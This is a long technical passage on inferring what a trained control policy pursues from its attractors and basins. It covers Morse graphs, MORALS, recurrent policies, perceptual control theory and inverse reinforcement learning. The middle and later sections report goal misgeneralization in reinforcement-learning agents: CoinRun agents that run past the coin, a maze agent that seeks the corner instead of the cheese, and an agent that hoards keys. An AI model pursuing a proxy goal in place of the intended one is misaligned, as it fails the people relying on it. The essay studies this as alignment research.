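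In Dash's graphs, exactly one arrow leaves each state, but here several may leave a cell because its infinitely many states need not all go to the same cell. If arrows from a cell lead to two attractors, the method leaves that cell undecided.

The size of the balls depends on a smoothness assumption called Lipschitz continuity, which requires a number L such that two runs that start a distance δ apart are at most Lδ apart after time τ. Every state in a cell is within d/2 of the nearest corner, where d is the length of the cell's diagonal, so a ball of radius Ld/2 is large enough. The graph then contains every transition that the real system can make, along with some that it can't, and any basin computed from the graph lies inside the true one. This guarantee requires that the analyst's value for L is not too small, and that value usually has to be estimated.

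The assumption applies to the policy as well as the environment. A network that outputs a continuous quantity, such as the torque of a motor, generally satisfies it. A policy that chooses among a few separate actions doesn't, because it switches actions abruptly at some boundary, and two states on either side of that boundary can lead to different trajectories however close they are. Hard collisions cause the same problem. In CoinRun, a tiny difference in position can decide whether the agent clears a pit or falls into it.

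For example, suppose that one step takes a number x between −3 and 3 to arctan(4x), a map that *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) uses to explain a later version of the method. Repeated steps move positive numbers toward 1.39 and negative numbers toward −1.39, while zero stays where it is. The slope of the map never exceeds 4, so L is 4. With 60 cells of width 0.1, the balls have a radius of 0.2, and the graph has two attractors, one covering the cells from 1.1 to 1.7 and the other those from −1.7 to −1.1. It assigns every cell except the two next to zero to one of the two basins. With only five cells, the radius is 2.4, arrows lead from every cell to every other, and the whole range appears to be a single attractor.

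### The pendulum comparison

Vieira, Granados and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, including a pendulum that has to be kept upright. They used one controller derived from a formula and another trained by reinforcement learning. They divided the state space into 65,536 cells and ran the system for 100 steps from each corner, which took about 6.6 million steps. To find the true basin, they ran the controllers from about 3.1 million starting states.

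The main competing method was a Lyapunov neural network, which learns a function that falls steadily as the system approaches its goal. The estimated basin is the region where the function falls this way.

A second version of the Morse graph uses far fewer simulations. In *Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees*, Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) fit a statistical model called a Gaussian process to a limited number of short runs and build the graph from the model's predictions. With 300 runs, they wrongly assigned 2 per cent of the pendulum's state space to the basin. Another 900 runs, started inside the estimated basin and at its border, removed these errors.

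The results for the formula-based controller were as follows:

| Method | Simulation steps | Share of the true basin found |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov neural network | 667.1 million | 98% |
| Morse graph | 6.6 million | 97% |
| Morse graph with a Gaussian process | 120,000 | 91% |

The *MORALS* paper reports the 97 per cent and the 120,000 steps together, but they come from different versions of the method. The plain Morse graph achieved nearly the same coverage as the Lyapunov network with about a hundredth of the steps. The Gaussian process version reduced the steps by another factor of 55 but missed more of the basin.

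The gap in coverage was much larger for the trained controller, where the Morse graph found 98.5 per cent of the basin and the Lyapunov network found 30 per cent. That controller brought the pendulum upright from only 19 per cent of all states.

The Morse graph is also more useful than the Lyapunov network for finding out what a controller does when it fails. For the formula-based controller, the graph contained three attractors, so the pendulum can settle in two ways besides standing upright. The Lyapunov network could not have found these other two, because using it requires assuming that the goal is an attractor, and it estimates only that attractor's basin.

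### How cells and short runs mislead

Cells that are too coarse merge attractors, as in the arctangent example. This happened with one controller for a simulated car that can't reverse. The Morse graph had a single attractor that covered 74 per cent of the state space, and the method identified none of the goal's true basin.

The duration of the runs matters just as much. If τ is very short, the runs hardly leave the cells they start in, and the whole space can look like one attractor. Even moderately short runs can make slow progress look like a permanent cycle. A trained controller for the same car seemed to have a ring-shaped attractor with runs of one second, but with runs of 40 seconds the estimated attractor shrank to 0.008 per cent of the space. When the car approaches the goal at the wrong angle, this controller drives a loop to correct it and then arrives, so the one-second runs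 alone would have suggested that the policy settles into driving in circles.

A goal also doesn't have to be an attractor. In a different lunar lander, with three state variables, Vieira and colleagues defined the goal as zero height and zero speed with any amount of remaining mass. These states form a line, and the system doesn't converge on it as an attractor. The Gaussian process model fitted the dynamics badly, and the method wrongly assigned between 1 and 22 per cent of the state space to the goal's basin, depending on the settings.

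### Compressing the state first

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A simulated humanoid with 67 variables would need about 10²⁰ cells even if the analyst divided each variable's range only in two. MORALS gets round this by building the Morse graph in a compressed space, usually with two dimensions. It trains three networks together on recorded runs:

- The encoder turns the full state into two numbers.
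- The dynamics network predicts what these numbers will be a short time later.
- The decoder reconstructs the full state from them.

The analyst then divides the compressed space into cells and uses the dynamics network in place of the simulator. This requires only recorded runs, so the method works even for a real robot that can't be placed in an arbitrary state. The attractors and basins it finds, however, are those of the learned model. If the encoder gives two states the same pair of numbers, the graph can't separate them, even if the robot would stand up from one and fall from the other. The recordings must also include enough starts near the border between success and failure, or the model may show only one attractor.

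*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to images. Its encoder receives a short sequence of black-and-white silhouettes of the robot, because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

Both teams tested whether the graph could predict the success of runs held back from training. The humanoid had to get up from the floor, and the robot hand had to push a cube to a target. The hand's recordings came from a real robot with 96 state variables. Precision and recall here refer to predicted successes, whereas in Dash's tests they referred to predicted failures. The F-score is the F1 score.

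| Robot | Input | Compressed dimensions | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | State | 2 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Robot hand | State | 2 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Humanoid | State | 2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Humanoid | State | 3 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Humanoid | Images | 2 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Humanoid | Images | 3 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The F-scores for the humanoid are misleading. The highest, 0.94, comes from a run of MORALS that returned the entire space as the basin of success and therefore predicted no failures. The score is high only because the controller succeeds from about 89 per cent of starts. Judging by its figures, the two-dimensional version would wrongly predict success for about 8 of the 11 failures in every 100 starts if the success rate were the same. The three-dimensional image-based version has a lower F-score, but it predicted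 all the failures correctly. It also wrongly predicted failure for 27 per cent of the starts that succeeded.

The pendulum is better evidence that the method works. Vieira and colleagues report that only 15 to 35 per cent of starts succeed in the simpler tasks. Predicting success from every start would therefore give an F-score of at most 0.52, far below the 0.89 that MORALS achieved.

The results also depend heavily on image quality. When Aladin and colleagues added random noise to the humanoid images, the F-score fell to 0.26 with two dimensions and 0.30 with three.

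### What a division into success and failure leaves out

These scores reduce the Morse graph to two outcomes. The humanoid's full graph in MORALS has 12 nodes. One contains the attractor where successful runs end, and four contain states that can still lead there. The method merges the other seven into one category of undesired behaviour. V-MORALS likewise labels every attractor except the successful one as a failure.

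That is enough for judging when a controller is safe to use, but the merged category contains most of the evidence about what a policy pursues. For example, a humanoid might reliably sit down instead of standing up from some starting states, and fall over and be unable to move from others. Sitting down might be its effective goal, while lying stuck on the floor probably isn't, but both count as failures in the score. An earlier draft of *V-MORALS* shows a real case of such merging, in which a cart that has to balance a pole had one attractor for success and two for failure. The pole fell to the left in one failure attractor and hung straight down in the other.

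The reduction can also influence which graph researchers accept. MORALS looks for exactly two kinds of outcome, and it restarted every training run that found fewer than two attractors. Aladin and colleagues chose the number of prediction steps partly because it gave a readable graph with few attractors. For the pendulum, they consider a graph with one attractor for success and one for failure more accurate than a graph with several. Yet their data came from MORALS, which identified three true attractors in the pendulum. The two-attractor graph may represent success accurately but merge two different ways of failing.

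An analyst who wants to infer a goal should therefore keep the full graph and look at the physical states behind each attractor. Repeating the compression with different dimensions and random seeds also helps, because an attractor that appears in only one version may be an artifact of the encoder.

### When the policy has a memory

When the policy is a recurrent network, its memory, called the hidden state, is part of the system's state. The closed-loop map then has to act on the environment and the memory together:

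(sₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁) = F(sₜ, hₜ),

where s is the state of the environment and h the hidden state. Leaving out h has the same effect as leaving out the lander's speed.

Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, show that whether a target is an attractor may depend on memory. Their network has to bring a sliding mass to rest at a target but observes only the mass's position. Early in training, the network pushes the mass back towards the target with a force k times the distance. The swings then grow by a factor of √(1 + k) at each step, or by about 28 per cent over a 50-step episode when k = 0.01. Because the mass overshoots further each time, like the light-seeking machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues described, the target is not an attractor. It becomes one only after the network learns to infer the speed from successive positions, which requires memory.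 Ger and Barak could follow this change only by analysing the network and the mass as one system.

Suppose an analyst moves the mass in the middle of an episode and sets it down at rest. The hidden state still reflects the old position, so the inferred speed is wrong and the network pushes against a motion that isn't there. A new episode from the same position starts with a blank hidden state, so the network pushes differently. Once training has made the target stable, both runs end there because this system has only one attractor. In a system with several attractors, they could end in different places.

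For a recurrent agent that balances a pendulum, studying the network or the pendulum alone gives a misleading picture of where the pendulum settles. Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024), in *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, trained such agents by reinforcement learning and looked for fixed points in the network's activity. They found a stable one corresponding to the upright pendulum and an unstable one corresponding to the hanging pendulum. Without a controller, the stability is reversed, and the pendulum comes to rest hanging and falls from the upright position. The paper didn't compare a push with a fresh start, but its result suggests why their outcomes could differ. When someone knocks down a balanced pendulum, the network's activity starts near its upright fixed point, whereas in a fresh episode with the pendulum hanging, it starts blank.

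*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that played the same maze or video-game level many times and kept their memory from one episode to the next. After several episodes, the agent's path and hidden state settled into a repeating loop. When the researchers disturbed either the physical state or the hidden state, the system soon returned to that loop. They also followed pairs of runs that differed by a tiny disturbance. Over 1,000 steps, the gap between the runs shrank in trained networks and grew in untrained ones. Tiny disturbances show that the loop attracts nearby states, but they don't show how wide its basin is. The agents also had different loops for different behaviours, so an agent's position alone doesn't reveal which loop it will join.

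For such a policy, the analyst can separate the effects of position and memory by moving the agent while keeping its memory, erasing the memory without moving the agent, and doing both. If the endpoint changes only when the memory is erased, the policy's destination depends on what happened earlier in the run. Restarts in TASAS require the same care, because an agent with a blank memory may leave a place where the original agent would have stayed, and the score would then miss a real trap.

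## Changing the environment to tell candidate goals apart

A map of a policy's attractors and basins in only one environment can't identify what the policy pursues, even if it is complete. In an ordinary CoinRun level, for instance, a policy would end up in the same place whether its goal was to reach the coin, reach the end wall or move right. To tell these goals apart, the analyst has to change the level until they lead to different endpoints.

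### Turning a goal into a prediction

Let G(c, e) be the set of end states that candidate goal c predicts in environment e. The environment separates candidates c and c′ if the two sets have no state in common:

G(c, e) ∩ G(c′, e) = ∅.

Wherever the policy then ends up, the result contradicts at least one of the two. The test goes as follows:

1. List the candidates, including ones the designer wouldn't want.
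2. For each pair, find an environment that separates them, and write down the predictions before running anything.
3. Check that the policy could reach each predicted end state from the chosen starts within the horizon.
4. Run the policy and reject every candidate whose prediction fails.
5. If several candidates survive, look for another environment. If none does, think of new candidates.

An environment in which the candidate goals predict m different outcomes sorts them into m groups, so n such environments can distinguish at most mⁿ candidates. For three candidates, two environments with two outcomes each or one environment with three outcomes can be enough. But the test can only choose among the listed candidates, and a goal that nobody has thought of may match a surviving candidate on every prediction so far.

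Rejecting a candidate goal also requires the policy to remain competent in the changed environment. If an agent falls into a pit on its way to a moved coin, the failure isn't evidence against the coin being its goal. Small changes are therefore better than large ones. Moving only the coin leaves the terrain and enemies unchanged, so an agent that could cross the level before presumably still can.

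Some candidate goals sound reasonable but predict too little. For example, a CoinRun policy might seek "a coin beside a wall". If the analyst moves the coin away from the wall, nothing in the level fits that description, so no result could count against the candidate. To test it, the analyst would need a level with a coin beside a second wall, perhaps halfway along.

### The test for the controlled variable

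Psychologists developed a similar method for studying people and animals. It belongs to perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to certain preferred values. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, traces the theory to work that William T. Powers and colleagues published in 1957. A controlled variable is a quantity that a system keeps near a preferred value by counteracting whatever would change it. The test for the controlled variable has five steps:

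1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Apply a disturbance that ought to change this variable.
3. Work out how far the variable would move if nothing opposed the disturbance.
4. Measure how far it actually moves. If it moves about as far as expected, reject the guess.
5. If it moves much less, check that the system's own action makes the difference.

In a hypothetical example, a small robot on a straight track always stops at the 6-metre mark, 2 metres short of a lamp at the 8-metre mark. It could be controlling its position on the track or its distance from the lamp. In one trial, the analyst pulls a belt beneath the robot to carry it 3 metres to the left. In another, the analyst moves the lamp 3 metres to the right.

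| Disturbance | Variable | Change if uncontrolled | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belt moves left | Position on the track | 3.0 m | 0.1 m |
| Belt moves left | Distance from the lamp | 3.0 m | 0.1 m |
| Lamp moves right | Position on the track | 0 m | 2.8 m |
| Lamp moves right | Distance from the lamp | 3.0 m | 0.2 m |

The belt is a state perturbation that disturbs the robot's position and its distance from the lamp equally. The robot cancels nearly all of the disturbance to both, so either could be the controlled variable. Moving the lamp is an environment perturbation. The robot then moves, although nothing has pushed it, and cancels 93 per cent of the change in its distance from the lamp. The analyst can therefore reject position as the controlled variable.

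Finally, the analyst disconnects the motor and repeats both trials. The belt should now carry the robot the full 3 metres, and moving the lamp should no longer move the robot. If the robot still followed the lamp, something other than its own action would be moving it, such as a magnet in the lamp.

Distance from the lamp has passed as a candidate goal, but the robot might be controlling how bright the lamp appears. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so if the analyst dims the lamp to a quarter of its strength, a robot that controls brightness will stop 1 metre from the lamp, while one that controls distance will still stop at 2 metres.

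### Why stability has to be compared with something

In Powers (1990), in *DEMO1*, a guide to a computer demonstration, the uncontrolled movement is known exactly. A person moves a handle to keep a cursor between two marks while the program adds an invisible disturbance. At every moment,

cursor position = handle position + disturbance.

If the handle stayed still, the cursor would copy the disturbance. In a typical run, the handle moves almost exactly opposite to the disturbance, with a correlation of about −0.95. If the two vary equally widely, the standard deviation of the cursor's position is only about a third of what it would be without control.

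The correlation between the handle and the cursor is about 0.2 or less, even though the cursor is all the person can see. An analyst who looked for the variable that the person's actions tracked most closely would probably dismiss the cursor, which is the variable under control. Good control makes the controlled variable hard to identify this way, because that variable hardly changes.

Stability alone isn't enough either. Powers gives the example of tree branches that stay still in a strong wind. An observer can infer that something opposes the wind, but it may just be wires holding the branches in place, so the test has to check where the opposition comes from.

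Marken describes how the test could apply to a beaver. One guess is that a beaver builds dams to silence the sound of flowing water. An experimenter could amplify that sound through a loudspeaker near the dam. The guess would be wrong if the noise stayed loud, but it could still be right if the beaver piled material around the loudspeaker until the noise stopped. The experimenter would then try other disturbances that ought to affect the noise, and even if the beaver countered them all, the conclusion would remain tentative. As of 2009, nobody had carried out this test systematically on dam building.

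Marken also warns against inferring the controlled variable from a single reaction. If a heater warms the air near a thermostat's sensor, the furnace will produce less heat. That looks like control of temperature, but according to Marken, a device that controlled humidity could react the same way.

The test applies to one individual at a time rather than to group averages. This suits trained policies, because policies from the same training procedure may pursue different things. If half of them sought the coin and half sought the wall, their average endpoint would not describe either group.

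To apply the test to CoinRun, the analyst can use the agent's final distance from the coin as the variable. Suppose the analyst moves the coin 20 squares to the left of its usual place. The final distance will stay near 0 if the policy seeks the coin, but will rise from 0 to about 20 squares if the policy ignores it.

A policy that always moves right fits attractor analysis less well, because it doesn't hold any variable at a preferred value. In an ordinary level, the agent's final position is stable only because the end wall stops it. To find out whether the policy or the wall keeps the agent there, the analyst has to remove the wall.

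### Moving the coin and opening the wall

Langosco and colleagues made both changes. They trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the episode. In the test levels, the researchers placed the coin at a random spot the agent could reach. The habit of running past it appeared consistently in agents trained from different random seeds.

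This is strong evidence against the coin as the effective goal, but it doesn't show whether the agent pursues the end wall or rightward movement. The researchers therefore changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The coin can't be in its usual place for this test, because touching it would end the episode. The table lists the behavior expected under each candidate goal.

| Candidate goal | Default level | Moved coin | Permeable wall, coin elsewhere |
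|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Right-hand end | At the coin | At the coin |
| End wall | Right-hand end | At the wall | At the wall, or back to it after passing through |
| Further right | Right-hand end | At the wall | Beyond the wall |
| What the agent did | Right-hand end | Usually ran on to the wall | Passed through in all 114 cases |

The default level can't distinguish between the three candidate goals of reaching the coin, reaching the wall, and moving right. Moving the coin separates the coin from the other two, and opening the wall separates the wall from rightward movement. Every time the agent reached the open wall, it passed through and kept going, which fits only the goal of moving right. The policy therefore has an attractor at the end of an ordinary level only when the wall stops the agent.

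The result is more striking because another part of the same network, the critic, would have suggested that the agent was pursuing the wall. These agents learn by an actor-critic method, in which the network has two outputs: the actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate guides training, but the agent doesn't use it when choosing actions. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In a typical run with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept walking into places that the critic rated lower.

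An analyst who assumed that the policy's goal was the state with the highest critic value would have concluded that the goal was the wall, and the test with the permeable wall would have proved that wrong. The behavioural test is better evidence in this case because it is based directly on the policy's actions.

The evidence still has two weaknesses. One is that the agents had no practice at staying beside a wall, because in training an agent that reached the end touched the coin, which ended the episode. A policy that had learned to approach walls might overshoot one because it had never needed to stop. Langosco and colleagues partly anticipate this by pointing out that a wall-seeking agent could also return after passing through. The agents didn't return, but they hadn't practiced that in training either.

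The other weakness is that an agent might seek coins but fail to recognise one in an unfamiliar place. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) searched a CoinRun network for features that respond to coins. When the coin always lay at the end of the level, one feature seemed to detect it. When the coin's position varied, several features responded to scenes with coins, but some of these scenes also contained buzzsaws or coloured ground. They call these results "somewhat inconclusive". The network apparently responds to the coin, but the response depends on the surroundings. Moving the coin therefore rules out the goal "go to the coin wherever it is", but the agent may still pursue coins in a more limited way.

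### How often would a policy that ignores the coin reach it?

Moving the coin distinguishes the candidate goals only if the coin lies off the agent's route. If it lies on the ground between the start and the end wall, an agent that just runs right will touch it and end the episode. The proportion of coins collected is therefore hard to interpret without a control.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent that had been trained with the coin always at the right. When the coin was placed randomly, the agent collected it in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. This is weak evidence that the agent pursues the coin even part of the time, because a baseline that ignored the coin and chose at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down collected it in 55.50 per cent of levels.

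With so many levels, the remaining gap of 3.63 points is far too large to be due to chance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that it comes from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, which lets it travel further and touch more coins along the way. To check this, they looked at individual runs. In one, the agent had passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind the agent. A coin-seeking agent would have turned back, but in that level the policy had settled at the wall. One such run is more informative than many levels where the coin lies on the route.

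The researchers also tested an agent that should pursue the coin. It analysed unrewarded images from 50 test levels and hypothesised that the reward was for reaching either the coin or the right-hand end. A human chose the coin hypothesis, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 time steps in the test environment. It then collected 71.70 per cent of the coins and turned back for one in the situation where the standard agent stayed at the wall, so the test can detect coin-seeking. Because even this agent missed more than a quarter of the coins, a rate well below 100 per cent doesn't by itself show that an agent isn't pursuing the coin.

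| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Moves right at random heights | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Agent retrained to seek the coin | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The standard agent's advantage is less than a quarter of the coin-seeker's, but both comparisons have flaws. The baseline can't dodge obstacles, so the comparison with it mixes interest in the coin with general skill. The coin-seeking agent had extra training in the test levels, which may also have improved its skill.

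A better control would use the same trained policy and hide the coin from it. Langosco and colleagues include a baseline of this kind, which counts how often an agent that treats the coin as invisible would touch it by accident. Their agents missed the coin and ran to the end less often than such an agent would, even when training had always placed the coin at the end. This suggests that the coin may have slightly affected the policy. Armstrong and colleagues report that the two papers used different baselines and that the scores aren't comparable, so this result doesn't directly contradict theirs.

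In the most direct version, the analyst would run the policy twice through the same level from the same start, once with the coin visible and once with it hidden but still in place. If the policy takes the same path both times, the coin had no influence in that level. If the policy chooses actions at random, the analyst has to repeat both runs many times and compare how often each path occurs. This control measures the coin's influence without requiring another policy of equal skill.

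### The corner of the maze

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in a video game where a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The maze varied, but during training the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

The maze experiment is a cleaner example of goal misgeneralization than CoinRun in one respect. An agent that always moved up or right would get stuck behind walls in many mazes, so reaching the corner of an unfamiliar maze requires some ability to navigate. The trained agent kept this ability but used it to reach the wrong place.

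What "the corner" means is still somewhat ambiguous. jbkjr and Langosco describe the policy as having learned a simple rule about actions, like moving right in CoinRun, while the later paper classifies it as having learned a location. Both descriptions predict the upper right corner, so moving the cheese can't distinguish them, but extending the maze beyond its usual corner could. Like the permeable wall, this removes what stops the agent. A policy that seeks the old corner should stop there, while one that learned to go up and right should continue into the new part.

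In both games so far, one candidate goal is an object and the other is a place or a direction. Both candidates can also be objects, as in another maze by Langosco and colleagues that tests whether the policy follows colour or shape.

### Keys and chests

In the keys-and-chests game, two candidate goals can have the same end state and differ only in how the agent reaches it. The agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. It earns a reward for every chest it opens but none for picking up keys. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

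Suppose a training maze has three keys and six chests, and each key opens one chest. The agent needs every key to earn the maximum reward, so a policy that pursues keys and a policy that pursues chests will both collect all three keys. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, the agent needs only half of the keys. A policy that efficiently pursues chests would pick up three keys and open the chests, while one that pursues keys would go on to collect the rest.

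The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although this earned no extra reward and delayed the reward for opening the chest. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

A commenter on the post by jbkjr and Langosco proposed a different reading, in which the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. Under both readings, the agent first gathers every key, so the main finding doesn't separate them. If the agent reliably goes on to the remaining chests once no keys are left, the commenter's reading is better. But a key-collector may also end up with every chest open, even if it opens the last one only by wandering into it, so the end state may not distinguish the two. The order of the agent's actions and how directly it goes to each object would be better evidence.

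One odd behaviour is evidence that the agent is interested in keys. The game displays the agent's collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them instead of opening the remaining chests. This helps tell the candidate goals apart, because a policy drawn to the image of a key would go to that corner, while one interested only in chests would not. On a basin map, the behaviour would show up as an attractor near the corner, which would be easy to dismiss as a place where the agent gets stuck. It happened only occasionally, so it doesn't settle what the policy does in the other episodes.

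### Which ambiguities new environments can remove

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward for each state from its behaviour, provides a theory of how well changing the environment can distinguish candidate goals. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why this inference can fail.

Representational unidentifiability arises when different reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each does not change which actions are best, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can distinguish them, but there is no need to, since they express the same preferences in different units.

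A reward that is the same in every state makes every action equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with it. Testing the policy in new environments therefore can't rule it out.

Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions explain the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in other environments. This is why it is hard to tell whether a policy is pursuing the coin, the wall or rightward movement, and observing the policy in new environments can resolve the ambiguity.

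Amin and Singh give the example of a gridworld in which the agent takes the shortest path from every square to a square x and stays there. Either only x is rewarding, or a second square, y, may carry a smaller reward, which the agent picks up only when y lies on one of the shortest paths to x. A basin map would show a single attractor at x in both cases, but an observer can tell the two cases apart by moving the walls. In one arrangement, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y instead.

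Such a choice also puts a bound on how strongly the agent prefers one state to the other. Suppose the agent discounts future reward by 20 per cent per step, as in Amin and Singh's simulations, and can either reach y in 4 steps and stay there or reach x in 11 and stay there. If it chooses y, then y's reward is at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of x's. Testing the agent in mazes with other distances would narrow the range.

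If the observer can design any environment, Amin and Singh prove that a small number is enough. Their procedure has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. Each environment tests all pairs at once, so it halves the number of contenders.
2. Measure every other state against these two. In each state, the agent can either stay or accept a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. By adjusting α, the observer halves the uncertainty about each state's reward in every round.

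The number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, finding the best state takes 7 rounds, finding the worst takes another 7, and the gambles take about 7 more, for a total of roughly 21 environments.

Few analysts have that much freedom. In CoinRun, for example, they can't easily offer the agent a lottery between two squares. Amin and Singh therefore also consider an observer who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. In their simulations, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They compared randomly chosen mazes with a greedy method, which selects the maze expected to eliminate the most remaining possible reward functions in the worst case.

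With a single maze, even the best method tested misestimated some square's reward by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27 with the greedy method and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. The greedy method reached the latter accuracy after only 16 mazes. An error of 0.97 is nearly the full value of a minor reward, so it could make a square with that reward look worthless, or a worthless square look rewarding. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because more mazes of the same kind added little new information. Choosing changes that distinguish between the remaining candidate goals therefore works much better than varying the environment at random.

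Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a related result for agents that choose actions partly at random. These agents maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied, so they take better actions more often but never rule any out. An observer can use the action frequencies to work out how much the agent prefers one action to another, which is impossible with a deterministic policy. Even so, one environment is not enough to determine the reward function. With n states and k actions in each, the reward function contains nk unknown numbers, while the policy supplies only n(k − 1). In a gridworld with 64 squares and four moves, that leaves 64 numbers undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent in sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant added to every reward.

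### When the policy is not optimal

These proofs hold only for agents that behave optimally in every environment, and trained policies often don't. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues describe, the standard agent stayed on the left, away from the monsters. An observer who assumed optimal behaviour would infer that the agent prefers the left-hand side to the coin and to the right-hand end. More likely, the policy couldn't cope with the monsters.

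An observer who infers an agent's preferences from its behaviour has to assume some link between the two. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out which errors in that assumption each standard model of the link can tolerate. In attractor analysis, a new environment therefore has to test competence as well as goals. One way is to include a version of each changed level in which the candidate goals lead to the same place, and check whether the policy still reaches it. If the policy can't reach the right-hand end even when the coin is there, its failure to reach a moved coin in the same terrain is little evidence of what it pursues.

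The constant reward fits every path through every level, so it can't be ruled out even for a competent policy. Environment changes can therefore show that "further right" predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour better than "coin" or "wall" does, but not that the policy has a goal at all. A policy with no goal that always presses the right-hand key would also pass through a permeable wall every time.

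## Deciding whether an attractor is a goal

An analyst who infers goals from attractors can mistake a place where the policy merely ends up for something it pursues, or miss a goal because the policy pursuing it never settles anywhere. Small changes to the test expose many of these errors. For the rest, researchers have proposed measuring how much better a goal predicts the policy's actions than some other explanation does, but the results depend heavily on which goals and explanations they compare.

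### Attractors that are not goals

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from any side and after any push that leaves it in the bowl. It has the plasticity and persistence that Nagel looked for, but it has no goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. Bedau tries out several extra conditions that might exclude such systems, some of them Nagel's, and finds a counterexample to each:

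| Extra condition | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | A pendulum on a rubber band, whose length varies with temperature, meets the condition but has no goal |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | A steel pendulum above a magnet meets it but has no goal |
| The restoring forces are coordinated | The kidneys and muscles that keep mammals' blood at about 90 per cent water fail it, although this system has a goal |
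| The system's own structure helps to balance disturbances | The marble meets it, because it wouldn't roll back if someone shattered the bowl |

Making the causes more complicated doesn't help either, since one can add parts to a pendulum indefinitely without giving it a goal.

The analyst can replace the trained policy with one that is inactive or acts at random, and run it in the same environment from the same starting states. If the replacement policy ends up in the same place about as often, the environment is enough to explain the attractor. For example, a trained controller must be doing something to hold a pendulum upright, but it may be doing nothing if the pendulum is left hanging down.

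This comparison can't rule out that the policy pursues the place, because a policy may pursue something that would happen anyway. To find out whether it does, the analyst has to add a disturbance that the environment alone wouldn't undo. A marble stays behind a ridge that blocks its way down, but an agent that pursued the bottom of the bowl would try to get around the ridge.

When a policy gets stuck, its own actions produce the attractor, so comparing it with an inactive policy wouldn't show that the attractor is a trap. Dash's competing attractors, for instance, come from errors in the network's estimates. To test for a trap, the analyst can block the usual route to the attractor and leave a longer one open. A policy that pursues the place should take the detour, while one that merely gets stuck there will probably get stuck somewhere else. Some policies can't manage detours at all, so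 the analyst should also block the usual route to a place the policy reliably reached in training. If the policy takes a detour to that place but not to the attractor, the attractor is probably a trap. If it reaches neither, the analyst learns little about its goals.

A state that ends the episode counts as an attractor by convention, whatever the policy would have done next. Letting the episode continue would show whether the policy stays there. For example, if an agent in CoinRun could climb out of a pit, one that had fallen in by mistake would presumably leave. But staying would be weak evidence that the pit was a goal, because the agent had no practice during training at acting after a fall. A more informative test is to move the pit and see whether the agent's path bends towards it.

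A policy may really seek the end of the episode. Suppose Brown and Young's maze, where an agent loses 0.1 points per move and an episode lasts up to 200 moves, also contained a pit. An agent that never found the object would lose 20 points, while one that jumped into the pit on its fifth move would lose only 0.5. Training could then produce a policy that heads for pits, and moving the pit would reveal this.

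### Stops on the way

A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans for two hours and then charges for one is at its dock a third of the time. If an analyst stopped many runs at random moments and plotted the robot's positions in a histogram, the highest peak would be at the dock. The robot would also find its way back to the dock from any room, even past a blocked door. The dock would therefore pass the checks for passive stability and for getting stuck, although the robot only uses it to be able to clean.

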